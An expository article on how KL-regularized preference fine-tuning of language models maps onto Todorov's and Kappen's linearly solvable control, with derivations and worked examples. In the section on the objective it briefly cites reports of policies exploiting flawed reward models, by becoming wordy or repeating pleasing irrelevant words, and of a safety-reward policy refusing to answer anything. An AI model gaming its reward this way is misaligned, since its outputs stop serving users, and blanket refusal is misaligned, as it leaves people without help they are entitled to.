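# Linearly Solvable Control and KL-Regularized Preference Optimization

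## What is being optimized when a model is fine-tuned on preferences?

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model to give responses that people rate highly. The usual method maximizes a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before fine-tuning. When the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, the problem closely resembles one that control theorists had already studied for other reasons. From 2005 on, Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov studied systems that move on their own and that a controller can steer, with a penalty for steering. They found that the central equation of these problems, normally nonlinear, becomes linear after a change of variable. Much of their work carries over to language models and image generators.

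### Language models as policies

A language model takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives π(y|x), the probability of the response y to the prompt x.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about choosing actions for reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy whether an action is one token or a complete response. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action, which is enough to state the objective.

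Pretraining on a large body of text makes a model good at predicting what people write, which is not quite what a developer wants. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should represent that misconception somewhere, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Developers therefore usually begin by fine-tuning on demonstrations of good responses. The resulting model typically serves as the reference model, π_ref. Reward-based fine-tuning starts from π_ref, and the penalty measures how far the model departs from it.

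### From comparisons to a reward

Demonstrations are expensive, and an open-ended question may have no single best answer to demonstrate. Comparisons are easier to collect. The reference model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human labeler picks the better one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a labeler may not know whether a response deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 but still be confident which of two responses is safer or more accurate.

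Turning such choices into numbers takes a statistical model, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a labeler preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of one unit gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of three units gives it 95%. We can derive this formula by assuming that the labeler perceives each reward with random noise added and picks whichever looks larger. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) classifies the Bradley–Terry model as one of these "random utility" models, with noise that follows a Gumbel distribution. Real labelers' choices also reflect fatigue, the wording of their instructions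 and disagreement about values, as Zhao notes, so the formula is best read as a convenient approximation.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates r from a pile of comparisons. Developers often start from a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response the labeler chose (the winner) and y_l the one the labeler rejected. If the network scores the winner at 2 and the loser at 1, the loss is 0.31; with the scores the other way round it is 1.31. This is ordinary logistic regression on differences of scores.

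Because only differences matter, adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt does not change the loss. A raw score of 4 therefore means nothing on its own and can't be compared with a 4 on another prompt. The comparisons also leave much undetermined about the scores of responses unlike those the labelers judged. In Zhao's example, if labelers tended to prefer detailed answers because the short ones left out important caveats, the network may learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality, and a policy trained to maximize its scores will then become wordy. This is one reason not to trust a reward model too far from its data.

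The reward r need not come from human judgments, because the formula for the objective doesn't depend on its source. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards alongside learning from human feedback as a main technique of post-training. With verifiable rewards, an automatic check of the answer can supply the score.

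### The objective

With a reward in hand, the developer looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

Both averages are over prompts x from some collection. In the reward term, the responses y come from π, so changing the policy also changes the responses being scored. This is the main difference from supervised learning, where the examples are fixed.

The KL divergence in the penalty term is the average log-ratio of two distributions, taken under the first of them:

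KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in nats, and the penalty coefficient β is the reward that the policy must gain to offset one nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the fine-tuned policy gives "yes" 0.73 and "no" 0.27. The log-ratios are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.378 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.616. Weighting them by the policy's own probabilities gives a KL divergence of 0.73 × 0.378 − 0.27 × 0.616 = 0.110 nats. A policy that always answers "yes" has a divergence of log 2 = 0.693 nats. The order of the two distributions matters, since flipping the ratio and averaging under the reference model gives 0.119 nats for the first policy. If the reference model gave a response zero probability, any policy that used that response would have infinite divergence,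 so fine-tuning under this penalty can only reweight responses the reference model could already produce.

Now let "yes" earn a reward of 0 and "no" a reward of −1.

| Policy | Chance of "yes" | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Partly shifted | 0.73 | −0.27 | 0.110 | −0.38 | −0.28 |
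| Always "yes" | 1.00 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.69 | −0.07 |

At β = 1, the partly shifted policy is optimal among all possible policies, not just the three compared here. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) uses the same numbers for a fair coin whose heads cost 1. The optimal controller biases the coin until heads come up 27% of the time, because biasing it further would add more to the KL penalty than it would take off the expected cost of heads. The optimal policy therefore still gives the worse answer about a quarter of the time. This may look odd to someone used to reinforcement learning without a penalty, where at least one optimal policy always picks a single action. At β = 0.1, answering "yes" every time is very nearly optimal.

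Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing divergence from the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, where plain maximization could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. According to Xiong and colleagues, without the penalty, a policy that maximizes a "safety reward" tends in practice to refuse to answer anything, and one that exploits a flawed reward model tends to repeat pleasing but irrelevant words. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the penalty makes the optimization problem well-posed.

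*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several studies from 2025 that report better performance without the penalty (β = 0), when only the reward is optimized. Much of the argument for the penalty depends on the reward being unreliable, so it is weaker where a program can check whether an answer is right, although the argument about variety still applies.

### Sequential choice and the Bellman equation

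Treating a response as one action ignores that the model builds it token by token. The standard description of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) for each step. For text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token.

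The value function V_π(s) of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect from state s onward. For episodes that end after a fixed number of steps, it satisfies

V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) · V_π(s′)],

with a value of zero once the episode is over. In words, the value here is the average reward of the next step plus the average value of wherever that step leads. So long as the policy stays fixed, this is a set of linear equations with one unknown per state, and standard methods solve it.

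Finding the best policy means replacing the average over actions by a maximum. The result is the Bellman equation for the optimal value:

V_max(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) · V_max(s′)].

(The symbol V* stands for the optimal value when the reward also carries the KL penalty.)

Taking the maximum makes the optimal value nonlinear in the reward. Suppose a road forks, and one reward gives 1 for turning left while another gives 1 for turning right. The optimal value under each reward is 1. Under their sum, either turn gives 1, so the optimal value is still 1, not 2. If a coin toss decides the turn instead, the values do add, with 1/2 under each reward and 1 under the sum. With the maximum, solutions for separate rewards therefore don't directly give a solution for their sum, and linear algebra no longer applies.

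The equation also makes the value of each decision depend on later decisions. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) explains this with a maze, where the value of going left now depends on which way one will turn at the next junction, and so on. The equation defines the optimal value only implicitly, as the solution to what Todorov calls "an unsolved optimization problem".

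Several methods still solve the equation reliably. Value iteration starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Policy iteration solves the linear equations for the current policy, switches to the actions that look best under the resulting values, and repeats. For episodes of fixed length, Chen and colleagues show that one pass from the last step back to the first is enough. But that pass has to visit every state and compare every action there, which is impossible for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different strings of ten tokens. The KL penalty helps because it turns the hard maximum into a smooth average, which leads to the linear version of the equation.

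### Two routes to the same optimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits the reward model first and then trains the policy against it. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) still describes this pipeline as dominant. Because tokens are sampled discretely, a developer cannot directly differentiate the reward with respect to the model's parameters. A policy-gradient method instead samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the log-probability of those that did better than expected while lowering that of the rest. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. The penalty is included in the score, r(x, y) − β · (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)), whose average over the policy's own samples is exactly the objective above. As Xiong and colleagues point out, the procedure often needs a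 reward model, a value network and the reference model in memory besides the policy, each potentially as large as the policy, and it is sensitive to its settings.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It uses the labeled pairs to adjust the policy, raising the odds of the winner against the loser relative to those odds under the reference model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to supervised learning. DPO can replace RLHF because the objective's exact optimum has a known formula, which lets us compute a reward from a policy. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. The two methods can still produce different policies, even though they share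 an optimum, because DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset. Xiong and colleagues argue that reaching the optimum from a fixed dataset would require even coverage of all prompts and responses, which no real dataset has.

A diffusion image model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, usually guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains. Developers also fine-tune these models on rewards, and *FestDPO* (2026) applies the same KL-penalized objective to generators that need only a few steps.

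A developer can learn little about the result of fine-tuning from the objective alone. They also need to know how much reward a given β yields and how much of the reference model's behavior is lost. They may want to know whether they can estimate the value of a half-written response from the reference model alone, before any fine-tuning, and whether they can combine a model tuned for helpfulness with one tuned for brevity without training a third. The control theory gives definite answers to all of these questions under its own assumptions, but those assumptions may not hold when the environment has its own randomness, when the penalty is not KL, or when training ends well short of the optimum.

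## What makes a control problem linearly solvable?

In an ordinary Markov decision process, finding the best action generally means trying every action on a list. In Todorov's version, the controller doesn't choose from a list but sets the probabilities of the next state directly, and is penalized for changing them from their uncontrolled values. Because probabilities vary continuously, a formula can replace the search.

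The passive dynamics p(s′|s) give the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the controller does nothing. On a road network, they could be a random walk that takes each road out of a junction with equal probability. The controller replaces p(s′|s) with probabilities u(s′|s) of its choosing. Each state has a reward r(s), and each step incurs a penalty of β · KL(u(·|s) ‖ p(·|s)), which is zero when the controller does nothing. Todorov uses state costs q without a separate β, and setting q = −r/β converts between the two notations.

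We can also think of the KL cost as a payment, as Todorov explained in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006). Before each transition, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, equal to log(u(s′|s)/p(s′|s)). The price is positive for states the controller has made more likely and negative for states it has made less likely. The controller then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects it if the price is negative. The KL divergence is the expected payment.

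### Deriving the linear equation

With these costs, the Bellman equation for the optimal value is

V*(s) = max_u { r(s) + Σ_s′ u(s′|s) · V*(s′) − β · KL(u(·|s) ‖ p(·|s)) }.

Now define the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(V*(s)/β), so that V*(s′) = β · log z(s′). The expected next value and the KL divergence are both averages under u, so they merge into one sum:

V*(s) = max_u { r(s) − β · Σ_s′ u(s′|s) · log[u(s′|s) / (p(s′|s) · z(s′))] }.

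The sum looks like a KL divergence between u and the product p · z. It isn't quite one, because the products p(s′|s) · z(s′) don't add up to one. They add up to

G(s) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s) · z(s′),

the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing the products by G(s) makes them a proper distribution, and the correction comes out as a separate term:

V*(s) = max_u { r(s) + β · log G(s) − β · KL(u(·|s) ‖ p(·|s) · z(·) / G(s)) }.

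Only the last term depends on u. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are equal. The best choice is therefore

u*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) · z(s′) / G(s).

With this choice the last term vanishes, leaving V*(s) = r(s) + β · log G(s). Dividing by β and exponentiating gives the linear Bellman equation:

z(s) = exp(r(s)/β) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s) · z(s′).

In Todorov's cost notation, this is z(s) = exp(−q(s)) · E_p[z(s′)]. At a terminal state, z(s) is exp(r(s)/β). The equation no longer contains a maximum, and a state's desirability is a weighted average of its successors' desirabilities, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the state's own reward. A control problem that reduces to this equation is a linearly solvable MDP.

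The optimal controller u* multiplies each passive probability by the desirability of the state it leads to, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A state's desirability doesn't depend on which state the system came from. Todorov describes the controller as directing the system toward good states without specifying how to get there, with the route emerging from the passive dynamics.

The fair coin from the previous section is the smallest example. Heads has cost 1, tails has cost 0, and β = 1. The desirabilities are e^(−1) = 0.368 for heads and 1 for tails, so G = 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684. The optimal probability of heads is 0.184/0.684 = 0.27, and the optimal value is log 0.684 = −0.38. Both numbers match the best policy in the earlier table, and computing them required no search.

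### Solving it

A coin toss ends after one step. The linear equation is more useful when a system can run for many steps and revisit states, because the value of a state may then depend on itself.

Suppose a robot is in a room with one door. Left alone, it goes through the door with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise stays in the room. Each step that it starts in the room costs 1, being outside costs nothing, and β = 1. The desirability of being outside is 1, so the desirability z of being in the room satisfies

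z = e^(−1) · (½ × 1 + ½ × z).

The solution is z = 0.225, which gives an optimal value of −1.49. The optimal controller raises the chance of leaving from 0.5 to 0.82 per step. Forcing the robot out at once would give a value of −1.69, with −1 from the step and −0.69 from the control.

A problem with many states has one such equation per state, and a standard linear solver can solve them together. Todorov estimates that this takes half as much computation as one step of policy iteration, which has to solve a similar set of equations for every policy it tries. Another method is to start with a guess for z and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation. Starting from 1, the robot's desirability goes to 0.368, 0.252, 0.230 and 0.226, and each step multiplies the error by about 0.18. Todorov proved that this iteration always converges if the system can reach a terminal state from anywhere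 and no state has a negative cost. In simulations on randomly generated problems, the number of iterations didn't systematically grow with the number of states.

Todorov tested the method on the standard problem of parking a car on a hill, using a grid of 101 positions by 101 velocities. Repeating the linear update took about a tenth as many updates as policy iteration and a hundredth as many as value iteration, and all three methods produced equally good controllers. These counts exclude the work the other two methods do to compare actions, so the real advantage was larger.

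The solutions also differ from those of ordinary control problems. On a small graph where every step has a cost of 1, Todorov compared two states at the same distance from the goal. From one state, every available move was equally good, so the controller could leave the random walk unchanged at no control cost. From the other, only one move was good, and steering toward it added a control cost of 0.6. The optimal value is therefore higher at states with several ways to succeed, even if none of them is shorter.

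Linearity also means that changing the goal takes little computation. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a matrix called the default representation, which depends on the passive dynamics and on the rewards of the non-terminal states. Once an algorithm has learned this matrix and knows the transition probabilities, it can directly compute the optimal values for any new set of terminal rewards. In an ordinary MDP, a new set of rewards generally requires solving the problem again.

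### The path-integral formula

The linear equation expresses z(s) in terms of the desirabilities one step ahead. The same equation applies to those states, so we can substitute it into itself:

z(s₀) = exp(r(s₀)/β) · E_p[z(s₁)] = exp(r(s₀)/β) · E_p[exp(r(s₁)/β) · E_p[z(s₂)]] = …

Continuing until the system reaches a terminal state s_T, and collecting all the exponentials, we get the path-integral formula:

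z(s₀) = E_p[exp((r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T))/β)].

The average is over trajectories that start at s₀ and follow the passive dynamics. Taking logarithms gives V*(s₀) = β · log E_p[exp(total reward/β)]. V*(s₀) is the value of behaving optimally, including the control cost, but the right side involves only uncontrolled behavior. We can therefore estimate the optimal value by running the system many times without a controller, averaging exp(total reward/β) over the runs, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by β.

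For the robot, the passive dynamics take it outside after exactly k steps with probability 1/2^k, at a cost of k. The average of exp(−k) is 0.184 + 0.034 + 0.006 + …, which sums to the same 0.225 as before. Averaging the costs directly gives 2, the expected cost without control, while the optimal controller reduces it to 1.49. Exponentiating before averaging gives more weight to low-cost trajectories, which a controller would make more common.

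The formula for u* gives a similar result for whole trajectories. When we multiply the optimal probabilities of the steps along a trajectory, the intermediate desirabilities cancel. The probability of the trajectory under the optimal controller is its passive probability times exp(total reward/β), divided by z(s₀). Two trajectories with the same total reward therefore keep the relative odds they had under the passive dynamics.

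### Learning from experience

A learner that doesn't know the passive dynamics or the rewards may have to work from observed transitions. It could apply the path-integral formula directly, but its average can converge slowly because the passive dynamics may rarely reach low-cost states (Todorov, 2014, lecture slides, *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*).

Z-learning makes use of every step instead of waiting for a trajectory to end. After seeing the system move from s to s′, the learner updates its estimate ẑ of the desirability:

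ẑ(s) ← (1 − η) · ẑ(s) + η · exp(r(s)/β) · ẑ(s′).

The learning rate η is a small number that decreases over time. Each update moves the estimate a little toward a target based on the state that happened to come next. For the robot, the target is 0.368 when it leaves and 0.368 times the current estimate when it stays. Once the estimate reaches 0.225, the two targets average 0.225, so the estimate stops drifting.

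Z-learning is usually compared with Q-learning. Both can learn about optimal behavior from a system that behaves randomly. Q-learning estimates a value for each action in each state and takes a maximum over actions in every update, while Z-learning needs only one number per state and no maximum.

A fair comparison with Q-learning takes some care, because Q-learning needs a list of actions and a linearly solvable problem doesn't have one. In Todorov's 2009 test, the system moved on a grid with obstacles and could stay put or step to any neighboring square, including diagonally. Every square except the goal had a cost of 1. For Q-learning, Todorov built a matching problem in which each square had as many actions as possible next squares, up to nine. One action reproduced the optimal probabilities exactly, and the others rearranged them, all at the same cost. This ensured that both problems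 had the same optimal values. Todorov also tuned the learning rates separately for each method and repeated every run ten times.

Z-learning approached the correct values faster, and the policies based on its estimates performed better. Both methods improved when they acted on their current estimates instead of moving at random. Z-learning's speed advantage fits an earlier test by Todorov, in which the two methods converged equally fast on a small grid but Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one. The tests were small, though, and used problems designed to meet the method's assumptions, so they don't show how well Z-learning would do when those assumptions fail.

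The Z-learning update is correct only if the transitions come from the passive dynamics p. If the learner acts on its current estimates, the transitions come from a different policy û, and it has to multiply the target by p(s′|s)/û(s′|s), a correction known as importance sampling. This requires knowing p, which the learner doesn't need when it only observes passive transitions.

### Shortest paths on the internet

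Todorov also used the theory to find the shortest path from every point of a network to a destination, a problem that has no KL cost of its own. The passive dynamics are a random walk along the links, and every point other than the destination costs ρ. With β = 1, the optimal cost combines ρ times the number of steps with the KL cost of steering the walk. Forcing the walk along one of d links costs log d, however large ρ is, so the optimal cost divided by ρ approaches the length of the shortest path as ρ grows.

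The test used a map of internet routers from 2003, with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. At ρ = 40, the linear method was about five times faster than a version of dynamic programming adapted to the problem, with both programs equally optimized. The true path lengths ranged from 1 to 15. The linear method overestimated each of them by less than one step, so rounding down gave the exact lengths.

If ρ is too small, steering costs push some estimates up by a whole step, and if it is too large, the desirabilities become too small for a computer to represent. For a router 15 steps from the destination, the upper bound on desirability is about 10^(−260) at ρ = 40 and about 10^(−456) at ρ = 70, and standard arithmetic rounds the second number to zero. Todorov solved the problem 500 times for each of ten values of ρ between 25 and 70, with random destinations, and found a comfortable range in which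 neither error appeared.

The speed advantage is over one dynamic programming method. Todorov suspected that algorithms designed specifically for shortest paths would also be slower, but had not compared them thoroughly.

### Where the idea came from

The change of variable predates both Kappen's and Todorov's work. Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), traces it to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger and credits Wendell Fleming with its first use in control theory, in 1978. Dvijotham and Todorov, in the review chapter *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (2012), instead credit the first use to Fleming and Mitter's *Optimal control and nonlinear filtering for nondegenerate diffusion processes* (1982). Fleming and Mitter showed that nonlinear filtering, which estimates a hidden state from noisy measurements, corresponds to a control problem whose Bellman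 equation can be made linear.

According to Dvijotham and Todorov, these results then remained "a curious mathematical fact" for decades, and nobody used them to solve control problems. In 2005, Kappen generalized them to continuous-time systems and pointed out that the solution is a path integral, which can be estimated by sampling. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005) explains that a simulation running forward in time can replace the usual computation backward from the end. Todorov, working independently, asked whether the same approach would work for arbitrary dynamics, and published the discrete version in 2006. The 2009 paper added most of the tests above, along with methods for combining controllers and for inferring costs from observed behavior.

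According to Patil's dissertation *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), path-integral control first appeared in work that Itami published in 2001 and 2003, which started from quantum mechanics. Dvijotham and Todorov also acknowledge that the minimization at the center of the discrete derivation had appeared earlier in Bayesian statistics, where p is the prior belief, exp(V*/β) corresponds to the likelihood of the data, and u* is the updated belief. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) traces the use of KL penalties in MDPs back to Todorov's papers and applies these penalties to problems where the controller cannot see the full state.

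### The conditions

Patil notes that under every derivation, path-integral control is optimal only when the Bellman equation can be made linear. Researchers have tried to remove this restriction, but in Patil's judgment nobody had done so satisfactorily by 2025.

The cost of control has to be a KL divergence. The derivation worked because the logarithm in the KL divergence combined with V*(s′)/β into a single logarithm, which most other penalties would not allow. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) provide a partial exception in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, which extends the theory to Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL. But their review chapter shows that this extension also turns the problem into a game against an adversary or, equivalently, a risk-sensitive control problem.

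The controls and the noise must be able to cause the same transitions, so the controller must be able to influence every random outcome and cannot cause a transition that would never happen by chance. Todorov considers this a more serious limitation than the KL cost, because it rules out disturbances the controller cannot counter. In a board game, for example, a player chooses a move but cannot bias the dice, whereas the theory assumes the player can also bias the dice by incurring a KL cost.

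The control cost also depends on the noise. Forcing an outcome that has a passive probability of 1/2 costs 0.69 nats, and forcing one with a probability of 1/1000 costs 6.9. A designer can't separately assign a low control cost to an unlikely transition. Changing β scales all control costs relative to the rewards but leaves their ratios unchanged. A transition that never happens under the passive dynamics is also forbidden to the controller, which stops it from jumping straight to the goal.

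Finally, future rewards must count in full. Much of reinforcement learning discounts them, multiplying a reward by a factor α < 1 for every step of delay. The derivation still goes through, and the optimal probabilities still have a formula, but the equation for z becomes

z(s) = exp(r(s)/β) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s) · z(s′)^α.

The power α makes this equation nonlinear, and the path-integral formula no longer follows. Todorov derived linear equations for the other common objectives: total reward up to a terminal state, total reward over a fixed number of steps, and average reward per step over an unlimited time. For the discounted case, Todorov observed in 2006 that repeatedly applying the right-hand side still converged quickly.

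A problem that doesn't meet these conditions can sometimes be approximated by one that does. For ordinary MDPs, Todorov constructed passive dynamics and state costs that preserved each original action's transition probabilities and cost. The controller in the new problem can also choose probabilities that no original action provides, so its solution is only an approximation, and Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error. In one test, a machine wore out over 50 time steps and an operator chose among ten levels of spending on repairs. The approximate policy cost 0.9% more than the optimal one, while a random policy cost 64% more.

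## Is fine-tuning a language model exactly such a problem?

Fine-tuning is exactly such a problem when the model answers one prompt and then stops. Single-turn text generation meets every condition of a linearly solvable MDP and simplifies some of the calculations. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on fine-tuning, gives most of the translation between fine-tuning and linearly solvable control.

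| Linearly solvable control | Fine-tuning a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt plus the tokens so far (the prefix) |
| Passive dynamics p | Next-token probabilities of the reference model, π_ref |
| Controlled dynamics u | Next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned policy, π |
| Transition to the next state | Appending the chosen token |
| Terminal state | A complete response, closed by an end token |
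| State cost q | −r/β for a complete response, zero before that |
| Desirability z | exp(V*/β), where V* is the optimal value of the prefix |

### Checking the conditions

Todorov's controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly, whereas a language model sets the probabilities of tokens. For text, these are the same thing. Appending a given token to a given prefix always produces the same longer text, and different tokens produce different texts. The only randomness comes from sampling tokens, and the policy controls all of it. (An agent that exchanges messages with users or runs software also receives text it didn't choose, so this condition can fail.)

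The reference model must also give nonzero probability to every transition the policy might use. Language models usually meet this condition because they give every token some probability. But as Zhao notes, the probability of a whole response can still be extremely small. If the reference model gives each token in a 100-token response a probability of 10%, a policy that always produces that response has a KL divergence of about 230 nats from the reference model.

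Future rewards have to be undiscounted, as they typically are in RLHF. Responses also have to end, which a cap on their length guarantees. The terminal state contains the complete response, so we can treat the reward for that response as a reward for reaching that state. A developer who also rewards individual tokens can assign each of those rewards to the prefix that the token creates.

Text generation avoids one difficulty of the earlier robot example. The robot could stay in its room, so the room's desirability depended on itself. A text gets longer with every token, so it never returns to an earlier state. The prefixes form a tree, and a single pass backward from the complete responses gives the desirability of every prefix.

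The last condition concerns the penalty. Todorov's controller incurs a KL penalty at each step, but the fine-tuning objective penalizes the divergence between two distributions over whole responses. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes a related mismatch in practice between PPO, which optimizes a policy token by token, and the original derivation of DPO, which treats the whole response as one action.

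The chain rule for KL divergence shows that the two penalties are equal. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Write s_t for the prefix before token t. Averaging that sum over responses from π gives

KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) = E_π[Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t))].

The left side is the penalty in RLHF, and the right side is the total control cost. Since they are equal for every policy, the token-level and response-level problems have the same objective and optimum.

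The prefixes on the right side must come from π, so changing the probability of an early token also changes which later penalties the policy incurs. This adds a term to the gradient that is noisy to estimate, so *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) replaces the exact penalty with an approximation.

### The optimum over whole responses

If we treat the response as a single action, the derivation from the previous section takes one step. For a given prompt x, define

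π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition into the objective gives

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero exactly when π = π*. The optimum is therefore the tilted distribution π*, which reweights each of the reference model's responses by exp(r/β). The objective's maximum value is β · log Z(x).

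The equation also shows that any other policy's objective value is lower than that of the best policy, π*, by exactly β times its divergence from π*. In the earlier yes/no example at β = 1, the reference model had an objective value of −0.50 and the best policy had −0.38. The difference of 0.12 is the reference model's divergence from the best policy.

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, call a distribution of this form a residual energy-based model. Such a model multiplies a base distribution by an exponential correction, which is convenient when the base is already good. But computing Z(x) directly requires summing over every possible response, so nobody can fine-tune a large model by listing responses and reweighting them.

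### The optimum over next tokens

Generating text requires a rule for the next token. Let s + a be the prefix s with token a appended. With no reward before the end, the linear Bellman equation becomes

z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · z(s + a),

with z = exp(r/β) for a complete response. The optimal controller becomes

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · z(s + a) / z(s).

By the path-integral formula, z(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of the prefix s. The optimal policy gives a token more probability than the reference model does if adding that token raises this average, and less if adding it lowers the average. When the prefix is just the prompt x, the average covers every response, so z(x) = Z(x).

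Multiplying this rule along a response reproduces the tilted distribution because, as on any trajectory of the optimal controller, the intermediate desirabilities cancel, leaving

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / z(x).

A sampler that follows the token rule therefore draws whole responses from π* without ever having to compare them.

Papers on reinforcement learning usually write the same result in terms of values:

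V*(s) = β · log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(V*(s + a)/β).

This is called the soft Bellman equation because it replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of the average, which approaches that maximum as β shrinks to zero. Many of these papers use Q-values, which measure the value of taking a given action in a given state. As *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) explains, the Q-value of a token is the value of the prefix it creates, so a single function of prefixes is enough to guide generation.

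### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 a prime number?" and every response is "Perhaps" or "Definitely" followed by "yes" or "no". The reference model gives each word a probability of 1/2. Since 91 = 7 × 13, "Definitely no" earns a reward of 2 and "Definitely yes" earns 0. Both responses that start with "Perhaps" earn 1. Let β = 1.

Working backward, we start with the complete responses, whose desirabilities are exp(r). Averaging over the second word gives the desirability of each first word:

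- z(Perhaps) = ½ × 2.718 + ½ × 2.718 = 2.718
- z(Definitely) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 7.389 = 4.195

Averaging these gives z = 3.456 for the prompt. The token rule gives "Perhaps" a probability of ½ × 2.718/3.456 = 0.393 and "Definitely" a probability of 0.607. After "Perhaps", both continuations are equally good, so their probabilities stay at ½. After "Definitely", the probability of "no" rises to ½ × 7.389/4.195 = 0.881.

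| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perhaps yes | 0.25 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| Perhaps no | 0.25 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| Definitely yes | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Definitely no | 0.25 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |

Multiplying the word probabilities gives the last column, and so does reweighting the four complete responses directly. For "Definitely no", the two calculations are 0.607 × 0.881 and 0.25 × 7.39/3.456.

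The penalties also agree. The penalty for shifting the first word is 0.023 nats. For the second word, it is 0.328 nats after "Definitely" and zero after "Perhaps", a weighted average of 0.199. The total for both words is 0.222 nats, the same as the divergence between the two distributions over complete responses. Subtracting this total from the expected reward of 1.462 gives 1.240, which is log 3.456.

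Both first words have an expected reward of 1 under the reference model, so a method that compared expected rewards would leave their probabilities at 1/2. The optimal policy gives a higher probability to "Definitely" because it can then steer the next word toward the right answer, and the desirability accounts for this later steering.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' theorem, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then normalizes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an actual Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the tilted distribution as the posterior.

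The derivation introduces an imaginary yes-or-no event, "this response is good", whose probability given a response is exp(r) at β = 1. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive, and Z is the probability that a random text from the reference model is inoffensive.

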